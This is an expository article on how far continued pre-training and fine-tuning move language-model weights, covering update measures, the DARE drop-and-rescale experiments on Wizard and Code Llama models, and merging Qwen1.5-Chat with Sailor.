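# Weight change in continued pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and what its size says about a model

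## Training stages, weight updates and ways to measure them

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its output depends on its weights, usually billions of numbers that the network applies to its inputs, and training adjusts them. Continued pre-training and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further adjust the weights of an existing general-purpose model. Continued pre-training uses a large body of additional text, often from a new domain or language, and SFT uses example prompts paired with the responses a developer wants.

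Researchers who compared weights before and after training found that continued pre-training usually changes them much more than supervised fine-tuning does. The gap matters in practice because people compress and combine models by doing arithmetic on the differences between their weights. It is riskier to infer how much a model's behavior has changed from the size of its weight change, because whether that inference holds depends a good deal on what counts as a large change in weights and in behavior.

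### From random weights to a released model

Next-token training uses text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that did come next, so it is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per weight, showing how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An algorithm called the optimizer uses the gradient to adjust every weight slightly, and the process repeats with the next batch of text.

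Pre-training does this from random weights, on trillions of tokens. The later stages start from weights that are already trained. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the data and settings of every stage for a family of open models, which makes Olmo 3 a convenient example. These are the stages of its 7-billion-weight "thinking" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The learning rate is an optimizer setting, explained below.

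| Stage | Data | Highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.93 trillion tokens | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.4 billion tokens | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Preference training (DPO) | 150,000 pairs of responses | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 prompts | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

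Mid-training is continued pre-training on selected, higher-quality data, between pre-training and fine-tuning. For Olmo 3, this data emphasized mathematics, code and question answering. Long-context extension continues next-token training on long documents. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss but usually counts it only on the response, so that the model learns to produce answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a better and a worse response to the same prompt and trains the model to increase the probability of the better one relative to the worse one, compared with the starting model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers (eight per prompt in Olmo 3), a program or another model scores them, and the optimizer makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

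Fine-tuning thus uses far fewer tokens than pre-training, but not always far fewer than the stages in between. Olmo 3's thinking model was trained on nearly as many tokens in fine-tuning as in long-context extension. The chat version of the same size, which answers without writing out its reasoning, was fine-tuned on only 3.4 billion tokens, a thirteenth as many as the thinking model. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) continued the pre-training of finished base models for 1.3 trillion tokens, about 29 times the 45 billion it then used for fine-tuning.

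Researchers use the names of training stages inconsistently. In *PRISM*, a study of mid-training across seven base models, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) complain that some authors use "mid-training" for long-context extension, others for a late phase of better data, and others for preparation for reinforcement learning. The amount of data described as mid-training also varies more than a hundredfold. The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats the term as another word for continued pre-training and gives a typical amount of 100 to 500 billion tokens. Runwal and colleagues used about 27 billion. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 3.2 trillion for the small open model SmolLM3, compared with 8 trillion for pre-training and 37.5 billion for all later stages.

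Recent pipelines blur the boundaries between stages further. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a model that went through a trillion tokens of distillation (training to imitate another model), then long-context training, continued pre-training on Indic languages, mid-training on software engineering and a short recovery stage, all under the heading of pre-training. Different stages also use similar data. Olmo 3's mid-training text deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces like those used in fine-tuning, and NVIDIA put fine-tuning-style examples into the 20 trillion pre-training tokens of *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). A stage's name is therefore weak evidence about what happened to the weights, which has to be measured directly.

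### The update and its size

The natural thing to measure is the update: the trained weights minus the weights from which training started. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, write it as

ΔW = W_POST − W_PRE

and call its entries delta parameters; other authors speak of a task vector. Adding the update to the starting weights gives back the trained model exactly, so whatever training did to the model is in there somewhere.

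A weight update is always relative to a starting checkpoint, the saved model whose weights are subtracted from the later model's. The difference between a released chat model and its base model is the sum of the updates from fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The length of this sum can be smaller than the combined lengths of the separate updates, because a later stage can undo part of an earlier one. In some pipelines, it isn't obvious which checkpoint to use. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-AI trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then trained a single model to imitate them all.

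Five measures of updates recur in the literature. Below, Δᵢ is the change in weight i, and wᵢ is that weight's starting value.

The simplest measure of weight change is the largest absolute change in any single weight, max |Δᵢ|. It gives an upper bound on the change in every weight, but one outlier among billions can determine its value.

Deciles describe the whole spread of the entries. They are the nine values that divide the entries, sorted from smallest to largest, into ten groups of equal size, and the fifth is the median. Some authors sort the signed entries and others sort their absolute values, so deciles from different tables may not be comparable.

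Relative displacement is the length of the update divided by the length of the starting weights:

‖Δ‖ / ‖w‖, where ‖Δ‖ = √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + … + Δₙ²)

The length, known as the L2 norm, is the ordinary straight-line distance extended to n dimensions. Dividing by ‖w‖ allows comparison between models or layers whose weights differ in scale. Runwal and colleagues compute it for each weight matrix separately.

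The fraction of weights changed is the share of weights for which |Δᵢ| / |wᵢ| exceeds a threshold. Runwal and colleagues set the threshold at 1% and report the share of weights below it as "sparsity". A weight that starts very near zero exceeds the threshold after a tiny change. Some authors instead count every weight whose stored value differs at all, so their figure depends on the precision of the number format.

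The cosine compares the directions of two updates, Δ and Δ′, from the same checkpoint:

(Δ₁Δ′₁ + Δ₂Δ′₂ + … + ΔₙΔ′ₙ) / (‖Δ‖ ‖Δ′‖)

The cosine between two weight updates is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Two random directions in n dimensions have a cosine of around 1/√n in size, which is practically zero for billions of weights. A cosine of 0.5 between two real updates therefore means that they share much of their direction, though each also has a part the other lacks.

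Which of two updates is larger can depend on which of these measures is used. For example, suppose a model has four weights, (1, −1, 1, −1), which form a vector of Euclidean length 2. Update A is (0.10, 0, 0, 0) and update B is (0.06, 0.06, 0.06, 0.06).

| Measure | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest entry | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Median absolute entry | 0 | 0.06 |
| Relative displacement | 5% | 6% |
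| Weights changed by more than 1% | 25% | 100% |
| Weights changed by more than 8% | 25% | 0% |

A has the largest single change, but B moves the weights farther overall and changes more of them, unless the threshold for counting a weight as changed is 8%, in which case B changes none. The cosine between the two updates is 0.006 / (0.10 × 0.12) = 0.5. Reversing every sign in B would move the weights in the opposite direction but leave all of B's figures in the table the same. Only the cosine would change, from 0.5 to −0.5.

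### How far one training step moves a weight

In plain gradient descent, the optimizer moves each weight by the learning rate times its gradient, so a weight that hardly affects the loss hardly moves. Most language-model training uses something else: Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced, or its variant AdamW, which also shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Leaving aside small corrections, the step is

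learning rate × m / √v

If a weight's gradient is steadily 0.001, then m is 0.001, v is 0.000001, and the ratio m/√v is 1. If the gradient were steadily 100, the ratio would still be 1, because the scale of the gradient cancels. The weight moves by the learning rate in both cases. The step is shorter when the gradient keeps switching sign from batch to batch, because m then averages out to nearly zero while √v does not.

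The learning rate is therefore roughly a ceiling on how far each weight moves in one step. Kingma and Ba note one exception, a weight whose gradient has been zero at every previous step. With their default settings, its first move can reach about 3.2 times the learning rate. Typical steps are smaller. *AdaMuon* (2025) cites a measured root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry) of about 0.2 for Adam's ratio, which makes an ordinary step about a fifth of the learning rate. *Muon Can Outperform Dedicated Continual Learning Methods* (2026) takes this factor to be 1. Either value works for rough estimates, but they differ by a factor of five.

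Learning rates for AdamW and Muon, a newer optimizer that DeepSeek-AI used for DeepSeek-V4, are not directly comparable. Muon works on whole weight matrices. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, its steps have the same root mean square as AdamW's if its learning rate is AdamW's multiplied by the square root of the larger of m and n. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that factor is 64.

The training stage does not determine the learning rate either. NVIDIA ran the long-context continued pre-training of Nemotron 3 Ultra at a constant 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, a twentieth of the rate in Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning.

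### How far the outputs move

A distance between weights does not describe what the model produces. For that, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the next token. If the first model's probabilities are P and the second's are Q, then

KL(P‖Q) = sum over all tokens x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' next-token distributions is zero when the models agree on every token's probability and positive otherwise. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "yes" and "no". The model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 before training, and 0.9 and 0.1 afterwards. The divergence from the old model to the new is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. In the other direction it is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Because the two values differ,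 a reported divergence is incomplete without its direction.

For a whole model, researchers average the divergence over many positions in a set of texts, so the result depends on which texts they use. A model fine-tuned on medical questions may diverge sharply from its starting checkpoint on those questions and hardly at all on poetry.

Some training methods build in KL divergence. DPO's β setting acts as an implicit penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. The last stage of DeepSeek-V4's training minimizes the reverse KL divergence, where P is the student model's probabilities and Q is the teacher's. This penalizes the student most for giving high probability to tokens that the teacher gives low probability.

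### Three different questions

Knowing how far a model's weights moved, how much its outputs changed or which of its abilities changed is not enough to determine the other two.

A model's weights can move without changing its outputs. For example, swapping two units in the same feed-forward layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output exactly the same, though the relative displacement of the weights may be considerable. Training does not swap units this way, but the example shows that distance alone does not guarantee a change in outputs. The effect depends on how sensitive the outputs are to movement in a given direction, which Fisher information and leverage measure.

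The size of a change in a model's outputs also doesn't determine how much its measured abilities change. In the two-token example, suppose the model always answers with the more probable token. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the divergence from old to new is about 0.46, but the answer is still "yes". If it falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer changes even though the divergence is only 0.0008. Tests of ability score answers, so a small divergence that changes an answer can lower a score more than a large one that doesn't.

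Olmo 3's preference training used 150,000 pairs in batches of 128, or about 1,170 steps, at a learning rate that never exceeded 8 × 10⁻⁸. At that rate, an Adam-type optimizer could move a typical weight by at most about 0.0001, even if every step went in the same direction. Over this stage, the 7-billion-weight thinking model's score rose from 67.8 to 75.1 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and fell from 94.4 to 92.4 on the mathematics test MATH.

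## Dropping parts of an update: Llama 2, Code Llama and WizardCoder

The observation that continued pre-training moves weights much further than fine-tuning goes back to an experiment by Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024). In *Language Models are Super Mario*, they set a random 90% of the entries in various fine-tuning updates to zero, and most of the models worked about as well as before. But setting only 10% to zero ruined a model whose update came from training that included several hundred billion tokens of continued pre-training.

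Dropping parts of an update saves storage. A company that offers many fine-tuned versions of one base model can store the base once and keep only an update for each version, but an uncompressed update is as large as the model. In *DARE the Extreme*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) shrank an update for BERT, a small older language model, from 417.7 to 11.4 megabytes by dropping 99% of it.

### Drop and rescale

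Yu and colleagues named their method DARE, for "drop and rescale". It takes an update and a drop rate p, and treats each entry Δᵢ separately:

- with probability p, the entry becomes 0;
- with probability 1 − p, it becomes Δᵢ / (1 − p).

Adding the result to the starting weights gives the new model. About a tenth of the entries remain at p = 0.9, each ten times its original size, and about one in a hundred remains at p = 0.99, a hundred times its original size. DARE needs no data or further training, and it does not account for which entries matter most.

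The rescaling keeps each layer's output right on average. Most of a language model's weights belong to layers that compute weighted sums, h = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where the x's are the layer's inputs. An update adds Δh = Δ₁x₁ + … + Δₙxₙ to that output. Under DARE, the expected value of entry j is

p × 0 + (1 − p) × Δⱼ / (1 − p) = Δⱼ

so for given inputs the expected addition to the output is still Δh. Without the division it would be (1 − p)Δh, which at p = 0.9 is a tenth of what fine-tuning put there.

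To check this, Yu and colleagues compared the vectors that each layer of a mathematics model, WizardMath-7B, produced before and after dropping. When they dropped 90% of the update and rescaled the rest, the cosine similarity stayed above 0.95. Without rescaling, the similarity fell to about 0.85 at a drop rate of 50% and 0.68 at 90%.

### How much the fine-tuned models could lose

The main experiments used the Wizard family of fine-tuned models: WizardLM for general instructions, WizardMath for math, and WizardCoder-Python for programming. These models have 7 to 70 billion weights and start from Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 or Code Llama. Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on eight language-understanding tasks. For each model, they raised the drop rate from 10% to 90% in steps of ten points, and then to 99%.

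Most models lost little performance when 90% of their update was dropped. With 99% dropped, WizardMath-70B still did well on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, but the 7B and 13B versions failed. Deng and colleagues got similar results with 7B models. WizardMath-7B's GSM8K score fell from 54.9% to 47.1% with 95% of its update dropped, and to zero with 99% dropped. Abel-7B and MetaMath-7B, two other mathematics models, also scored zero with 99% dropped.

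Larger models do not always tolerate more dropping, though. WizardLM-70B did badly on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instruction following, at a drop rate of only 90%. Yu and colleagues suggest that this task is harder and needs more of the update, whose entries depend more on one another, but they did not test this.

For these updates, dropping the smallest entries was usually no better than dropping random ones. With 95% dropped, MetaMath-7B scored 58.2% on GSM8K under DARE and 22.8% when Deng and colleagues kept the largest entries instead. The small entries evidently matter a good deal in combination. Rescaling the largest entries doesn't solve the problem. When Yu and colleagues tried it on a 7B model with 70% dropped, the GSM8K score fell from 46.70 to 0.37. The largest entries already account for a disproportionate share of the update, so multiplying them makes the change too large.

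DARE soon became a tool for merging models. Task arithmetic, a common merging method, scales the updates of several models and adds them to their shared starting checkpoint. Merging WizardLM-13B, WizardMath-13B and a code model this way, with DARE applied first, gave an AlpacaEval score of 69.28, against 67.20 for WizardLM alone. The same merge without DARE scored 69.03, so DARE added only 0.25 points. DARE helped more with TIES-Merging, which trims small entries and resolves sign conflicts before adding the updates. There it raised the score for the same three models from 65.91 to 72.50. Yu and colleagues left their best code model, WizardCoder-Python-13B, out of these merges because it did not start from Llama 2.

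### One model, two starting checkpoints

WizardCoder-Python-13B has a longer history than the other models. *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained Llama 2 13B on 500 billion tokens, 85% of them code, then on 100 billion tokens of mostly Python data and for 10,000 steps on long sequences, or roughly another 20 billion tokens. The result was Code Llama - Python 13B, which the WizardCoder developers fine-tuned. Yu and colleagues mention only the first 500 billion tokens of Meta's additional training.

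Yu and colleagues measured WizardCoder's update both from Code Llama - Python, which captures only the fine-tuning, and from Llama 2, which captures all the training since. Applying DARE to the update from Code Llama did little harm. But dropping 10% of the update from Llama 2 reduced WizardCoder's score from 63.41% to zero on HumanEval and from 55.4% to zero on MBPP, two tests in which a model writes short Python programs.

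Their statistics show how different the entries of the two updates are. The third column below gives the range around zero that contains the middle 80% of the entries.

| Final model | Measured from | 80% of entries within | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama-2-13b-code-alpaca | Llama 2 13B | 0.00003 | 0.084 |
| WizardCoder-Python-13B | Code Llama - Python 13B | 0.00018 | 0.0019 |
| WizardMath-13B | Llama 2 13B | 0.0006 | 0.0074 |
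| WizardLM-13B | Llama 2 13B | 0.0016 | 0.048 |
| WizardCoder-Python-13B | Llama 2 13B | 0.038 | 2.4 |

The typical entry in WizardCoder's update is about 210 times as large when measured from Llama 2 as when measured from Code Llama. At least 60% of the entries measured from Llama 2 exceed 0.015. The ratio is high partly because WizardCoder's fine-tuning changed the weights so little; its update from Llama 2 is only about 24 times as large as WizardLM's update. The largest of the four fine-tuning updates in the table is more than 50 times as large as the smallest.

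WizardCoder's final weights are the same whether the change is measured from Llama 2 or from Code Llama, but the starting point determines the value a weight returns to when DARE drops its entry. Suppose a weight is 0.0400 in Llama 2, 0.0100 in Code Llama and 0.0101 in WizardCoder. Dropping the entry measured from Code Llama returns the weight to 0.0100, which hardly matters. Dropping the entry measured from Llama 2 returns it to 0.0400, even though 600 billion tokens of training have adapted the surrounding weights to a value near 0.0100.

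Dropping a tenth of the update's entries at random damaged abilities that Llama 2 already had. Llama 2 13B scores 20.1% on HumanEval, according to Rozière and colleagues, so removing the whole update would bring the score back to about 20. The model that kept nine tenths of the update scored zero, which is lower than losing everything the update had taught it about code would explain.

Even after so much further training, a Code Llama model is still easy to recognise as a descendant of Llama 2. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) shuffled the internal units of one model many times and compared each shuffled copy with the other model. If the two models had separate random starts, the original order should match no better than a shuffled one. For CodeLlama-7b and Llama 2 7B, the original order gave a smaller L2 distance than all 99 shuffles, and a more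 sensitive test gave a p-value too small for the computer to represent. A raw distance doesn't capture this shared arrangement, which may be why earlier researchers found some related models further apart in L2 distance than some unrelated ones.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the models' next-token probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence. By that measure, CodeLlama-7b was slightly further from Llama 2 than Amber, a model of the same design that other developers trained from scratch. Orca-2-7b, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than either.

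### Why the proof does not predict the failure

The proof that DARE preserves expected outputs applies to WizardCoder's update whether it is measured from Llama 2 or Code Llama, at any drop rate below 100% and for entries of any size. But DARE makes only one random draw, while an expected value is an average over many.

Suppose fine-tuning adds exactly 1 to some output, through 100 inputs that contribute 0.01 each. At a drop rate of 99%, each surviving contribution is scaled up to 1. One survives on average, so the expected addition is still 1. But in 37% of draws none survives and the addition is 0, and in 26% at least two survive and the addition is 2 or more. If the same addition came through 10,000 inputs contributing 0.0001 each, about 100 would survive, and the total would typically be within 0.1 of the right value. Larger models have wider layers, which may partly explain why they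 tolerate more dropping.

The missing quantity is the variance. For a single entry under DARE it is

Δᵢ² × p / (1 − p)

and its square root, the typical error in the weight, is |Δᵢ| × √(p / (1 − p)). That is a third of the entry's size at a drop rate of 10%, three times its size at 90% and about ten times at 99%.

These factors explain the WizardCoder result. An entry at the edge of the middle 80% is 0.00018 when measured from Code Llama, and dropping 90% of the update gives a typical error of about 0.0005. Measured from Llama 2, the entry is 0.038, and dropping only 10% gives an error of about 0.013, more than twenty times as large. To bring that error down to 0.0005, one could drop only about one entry in 5,000. Equal errors in the weights needn't do equal damage, but a difference this large makes it unsurprising that the model broke when the update was measured from Llama 2.

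The proof also takes a layer's inputs as given. In a whole network, a layer's noisy output passes through a nonlinear function and becomes the next layer's input. The average output of a nonlinear function generally differs from its output at the average input, so even the expected output of the full model can change.

Deng and colleagues replaced the statement about averages with a bound on the error itself. Write cⱼ = Δⱼxⱼ for the contribution of input j to an output. For drop rates above one half, their bound simplifies to the following: with probability at least 1 − γ, the error in the output is no larger than

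√(2p / (1 − p)) × √(c₁² + … + cₙ²) × √ln(2/γ)

The error can grow because the drop rate is high, because the entries are large or because the inputs that they multiply are large.

If variance is the problem, a smaller rescaling factor should help at high drop rates, even though it no longer preserves the expected output, as Yu and colleagues had proved DARE does. Deng and colleagues tried this by dividing the surviving entries by a number q larger than 1 − p. For BERT on SST-2, which involves judging whether film reviews are favourable, the best multiplier with 99% of entries dropped was about 30 instead of 100. Tuning the multiplier on validation data raised accuracy from 51.0%, no better than guessing, to 85.6%. The same kind of tuning raised WizardMath-7B from zero to 35.6% on GSM8K.

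Deng and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT with a penalty that pulled its weights back towards their starting values, then used ordinary DARE to drop 99% of the update's entries. The SST-2 score after dropping was 88.2% with the penalty and 51.0% without it, although the two models' scores had differed by less than half a point before dropping. This is better evidence about size than the WizardCoder comparison, because the starting model, task and training stage were all the same. WizardCoder's two updates differ in length, in the training stages they cover and in the checkpoint that dropped entries return to. The penalty could have changed the update's direction as well as its length, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate length, but it does show that the training stage alone doesn't determine whether DARE works.

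### The 0.002 rule of thumb

Yu and colleagues concluded that DARE works when the entries of an update are relatively small, for example within 0.002, and may fail otherwise. They add that continued pre-training can quickly take entries to around 0.03, a figure that comes from a single lineage, Code Llama's. A threshold like 0.002 is useful to developers deciding whether to try DARE on a new model. It separates the 13B updates in the table, but so would any other threshold between 0.0016 and 0.038, because the table has no values in that range.

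The encoder models already don't quite fit the rule. On the two largest fine-tuning tasks, the middle 80% of entries reached 0.0032 and 0.0027 for BERT, and 0.0033 and 0.0035 for RoBERTa. Yu and colleagues still say the encoder models in general can lose 90% of their updates without much harm.

Small entries do not guarantee success either, because the rule does not account for the drop rate. The average absolute entry in WizardMath-7B's update is 0.0004, a fifth of the threshold, but the model still scored zero when 99% of the entries were dropped. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a half-billion-weight Qwen2 model on mathematics, and its score fell from 42% to zero when 95% were dropped.

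They also found a second update that fails at low drop rates. The entries of MetaMath-llema-7B's update, measured from Llama 2, have an average absolute value of 0.017. Its GSM8K score fell from 64.5% to 51.0% when 10% of the update was dropped at random, and to zero when 30% was dropped. Here keeping the largest entries worked much better, with a score of 61.0% at a drop rate of 30%. Deng and colleagues present this as a case of fine-tuning on large datasets. The model's name and data suggest that it came from Llemma, a mathematics model that Zhu and colleagues trace back to Llama 2 through Code Llama, with 750 billion tokens of training in between. If so, most of its "fine-tuning update" is continued pre-training, as with WizardCoder's.

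WizardCoder's median absolute entry, measured from Llama 2, is between 0.015 and 0.025, not far from MetaMath-llema's average. Yet dropping 10% of the entries reduced WizardCoder's score to zero, while MetaMath-llema kept most of its score. The size of the entries alone doesn't explain this difference, and because both the tests and the models differ, we can't tell which of them does.

Raw units are also somewhat arbitrary. Each feed-forward layer in a Llama-type model computes two sets of numbers from its input, multiplies them together pair by pair and applies a third weight matrix, D, to the result. Multiplying U, the matrix that produces one of those sets, by ten and dividing D by ten leaves every output of the model unchanged. But it also makes the entries of the update to U ten times as large, so an entry of 0.0005 becomes 0.005 and crosses the threshold. DARE still produces the same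 outputs as before if it drops the same entries. No cut-off in raw units can therefore hold for all models, although one may work well enough within a family of models whose weights have similar scales.

### Does fine-tuning only unlock abilities?

Yu and colleagues also concluded that supervised fine-tuning unlocks abilities a model already has and does not introduce new ones. For part of their evidence, they dropped whole weights (the starting value plus the update) instead of entries of the update. Dropping 10% took WizardLM-13B from 67.20 to 8.56 on AlpacaEval, WizardMath-13B from 64.22% to 0.38% on GSM8K, and WizardCoder-Python-13B from 63.41% to zero on HumanEval. They reasoned that the knowledge must therefore be in the pre-trained weights.

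The experiment can't support that. Setting a tenth of a network's weights to zero destroys structure built in pre-training, regardless of what fine-tuning did afterwards. If fine-tuning had taught a model a programming language that was absent from its pre-training data, the new ability would still depend on the old weights for reading the question and producing text, so zeroing a tenth of them would destroy it too. We would expect a collapse under both hypotheses, so observing one doesn't favour either. Yu and colleagues also didn't report the obvious control, which is to zero a tenth of the base models' weights.

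Most of an update can be dropped because fine-tuning spreads its effect over many entries, any tenth of which is enough to reproduce it. A new ability could be spread out this way as easily as an old one, so we can't tell from this finding either whether fine-tuning added an ability or drew on one the model already had.

A more direct test is to give a model many attempts at each problem. If fine-tuning only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, it should raise the share of problems solved on the first attempt much more than the share solved at least once in a hundred attempts. Rozière and colleagues published both figures for their 13B models on HumanEval. Code Llama - Instruct is Code Llama after fine-tuning on about 5 billion tokens.

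| 13B model | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 20.1% | 61.2% |
| Code Llama | 36.0% | 89.8% |
| Code Llama - Instruct | 42.7% | 91.6% |
| Code Llama - Python | 43.3% | 94.1% |

Fine-tuning Code Llama into the Instruct version raised the share of HumanEval problems solved on the first attempt by 6.7 percentage points and the share solved within a hundred attempts by 1.8. On MBPP, the first share rose by 2.4 points and the second fell by 3.0. This is roughly the pattern expected if fine-tuning unlocks abilities the model already has, although at 34B the first-attempt score on HumanEval fell from 48.8% to 41.5%. Continued pre-training, by contrast, raised the share of HumanEval problems solved within a hundred attempts by about 29 points for Code Llama and 33 for the Python version, which is hard to describe as bringing out what Llama 2 could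 already do.

WizardCoder solved 63.41% of the problems on its first attempt, more than Llama 2 solved in a hundred attempts, so training between the two models added abilities that a hundred attempts did not bring out of Llama 2. But WizardCoder's score is far below the 94.1% that Code Llama - Python reached within a hundred attempts, so the fine-tuning stage may have only made good answers more likely. These totals don't show whether the models solved the same problems, and failing a hundred times doesn't prove that a model could never succeed. Still, the inference that training unlocked existing abilities looks reasonable when WizardCoder's update is measured from Code Llama, and looks wrong when it is measured from Llama 2.

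## Merging a chat model with a continued pre-trained one: Qwen1.5-Chat and Sailor

Suppose a developer continues the pre-training of a base model on Thai and Vietnamese text. The new model handles those languages better, but it isn't a chatbot. If someone has already fine-tuned the same base model for chat, the developer could add the weight changes from that fine-tuning to the new model instead of fine-tuning it separately.

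In *Extend Model Merging from Fine-Tuned to Pre-Trained Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Yu and colleagues, the same five researchers who proposed DARE, merged two descendants of the Qwen1.5 base model. One was Qwen1.5-Chat, a fine-tuned chatbot, and the other was Sailor, whose developers had continued Qwen1.5's pre-training on South-East Asian languages. Yu and colleagues found that the common merging methods did badly, and they attributed this to the very different sizes of the two updates. Other researchers have since combined continued pre-training with chat tuning successfully, though some of their training runs were very short.

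### Task arithmetic and TIES

Task arithmetic, the method behind the Wizard merges in the previous section, multiplies every update by the same scale λ. For two updates A and B, the merged weights are

W_merged = W_PRE + λ × (Δ_A + Δ_B)

Setting λ = 1 adds both updates in full, and setting λ = 0.5 gives the unweighted average of the two models' weights.

TIES-Merging, which Yadav and colleagues proposed in 2023, works in three steps:

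1. In each update, keep a set fraction of the entries, the largest ones, and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight i, add the remaining entries aᵢ and bᵢ and note the sign of the sum: sᵢ = sign(aᵢ + bᵢ).
3. Average only the non-zero entries that have the sign sᵢ, multiply the average by λ and add it to the starting weight.

The second step favors the larger update. Suppose chat tuning changed a weight by +0.0004 and Sailor's training changed it by −0.0050. The sum is negative, so TIES discards the chat entry and keeps −0.0050. If Sailor's change had been +0.0050, the signs would match and TIES would take the average, 0.0027. TIES therefore keeps Sailor's whole change where the chat update has the opposite sign and roughly halves it where the signs match.

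Task arithmetic has a different problem because it multiplies both updates by the same λ. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which a larger scale strengthens the skills that the updates carry but puts the base model's general abilities at risk. If one update is more than ten times as large as the other, a λ low enough to keep the large one from damaging those abilities may leave too little of the small one. Each update could have its own scale, but the number of combinations in a grid search grows exponentially with the number of models.

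The scale matters even when the updates point in unrelated directions. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025), the fine-tuned models' updates were nearly perpendicular. Summing them produced a longer combined update, and accuracy fell quickly as λ rose. When the sum was divided by the total of the models' weights in the merge, results hardly changed until λ reached extreme values such as 10.

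### How different the two updates are

Yu and colleagues published the deciles of each update's entries, with their signs kept. The table gives the upper deciles in units of 0.0001, and the lower deciles mirror them below zero. A 90% point of 57 therefore means that about 80% of entries lie between −0.0057 and 0.0057.

| Model | Measured from | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | Qwen1.5-7B | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.27 |
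| Sailor-7B | Qwen1.5-7B | 11 | 23 | 37 | 57 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | Qwen1.5-14B | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.27 |
| Sailor-14B | Qwen1.5-14B | 15 | 31 | 51 | 78 |
| llama-2-13b-code-alpaca | Llama 2 13B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| WizardMath-13B | Llama 2 13B | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| WizardLM-13B | Llama 2 13B | 3 | 6 | 10 | 16 |

At the 90% point, Sailor's update is about 13 times as large as the chat update for the 7B models and 18 times as large for the 14B models. The gap between two fine-tuned models from the previous section, WizardLM and the code-alpaca model, is larger, at 50-fold. WizardLM's update is a little under four times as large as Qwen1.5-7B-Chat's, and Sailor-7B's is a little under four times as large as WizardLM's, though these comparisons are rough because the base models differ.

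### What the merged models could still do

For the 14B models, Yu and colleagues measured chat skill by the average of six English tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and language skill by the average of 13 scores on South-East Asian tests. Six of the 13 scores come from question-answering tests where the model writes the answer, and the other seven come from tests where it picks one of several options. The last two columns average each kind separately, using the published scores.

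| 14B model | English | South-East Asian | Written answers | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 (base) | 66.65 | 59.12 | 67.8 | 51.7 |
| Qwen1.5-Chat | 68.08 | 53.74 | 52.0 | 55.2 |
| Sailor | 64.02 | 59.90 | 65.2 | 55.3 |
| Merged by task arithmetic | 66.30 | 40.72 | 19.9 | 58.6 |
| Merged by TIES | 49.56 | 27.55 | 5.1 | 46.8 |
| Merged by WIDEN | 66.75 | 59.67 | 63.6 | 56.3 |

Merging with task arithmetic lowered Sailor's multilingual average by 19 points, and merging with TIES lowered it by 32. WIDEN, the method Yu and colleagues designed for this problem, barely lowered it.

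In these languages, task arithmetic lost points only on written answers, which the averages don't show. Its merged model beat both parents on multiple choice, so adding the updates did not wipe out what Sailor had learned about the languages. The English tests have the same pattern. The score on GSM8K, which requires a written solution, fell from the chat model's 68.08 to 53.98, while the five multiple-choice scores all stayed within one point of the chat model's or rose.

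To choose correctly, a model only has to give the right option the highest probability, but a written answer can go wrong at any token. Some of the loss could also come from format, because the tests reward answers that match a short reference text. Chat tuning alone had already lowered the written-answer average from 67.8 to 52.0. We can't tell from the scores whether the merged model's answers were nonsense or just too long.

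These tests also make it hard to tell whether a merge succeeded. The untouched 14B base model scores 59.12 on the South-East Asian tests, only 0.78 below Sailor, and 66.65 on the English ones, 1.43 below the chat model. A merged model could therefore score well on both without gaining much from either parent. The 7B results are more informative about languages because the gap is wider, with Sailor at 58.52 and the base model at 55.63. WIDEN's merge scored 56.27, which keeps about a fifth of Sailor's gain. Task arithmetic scored 51.07 and TIES 27.60.

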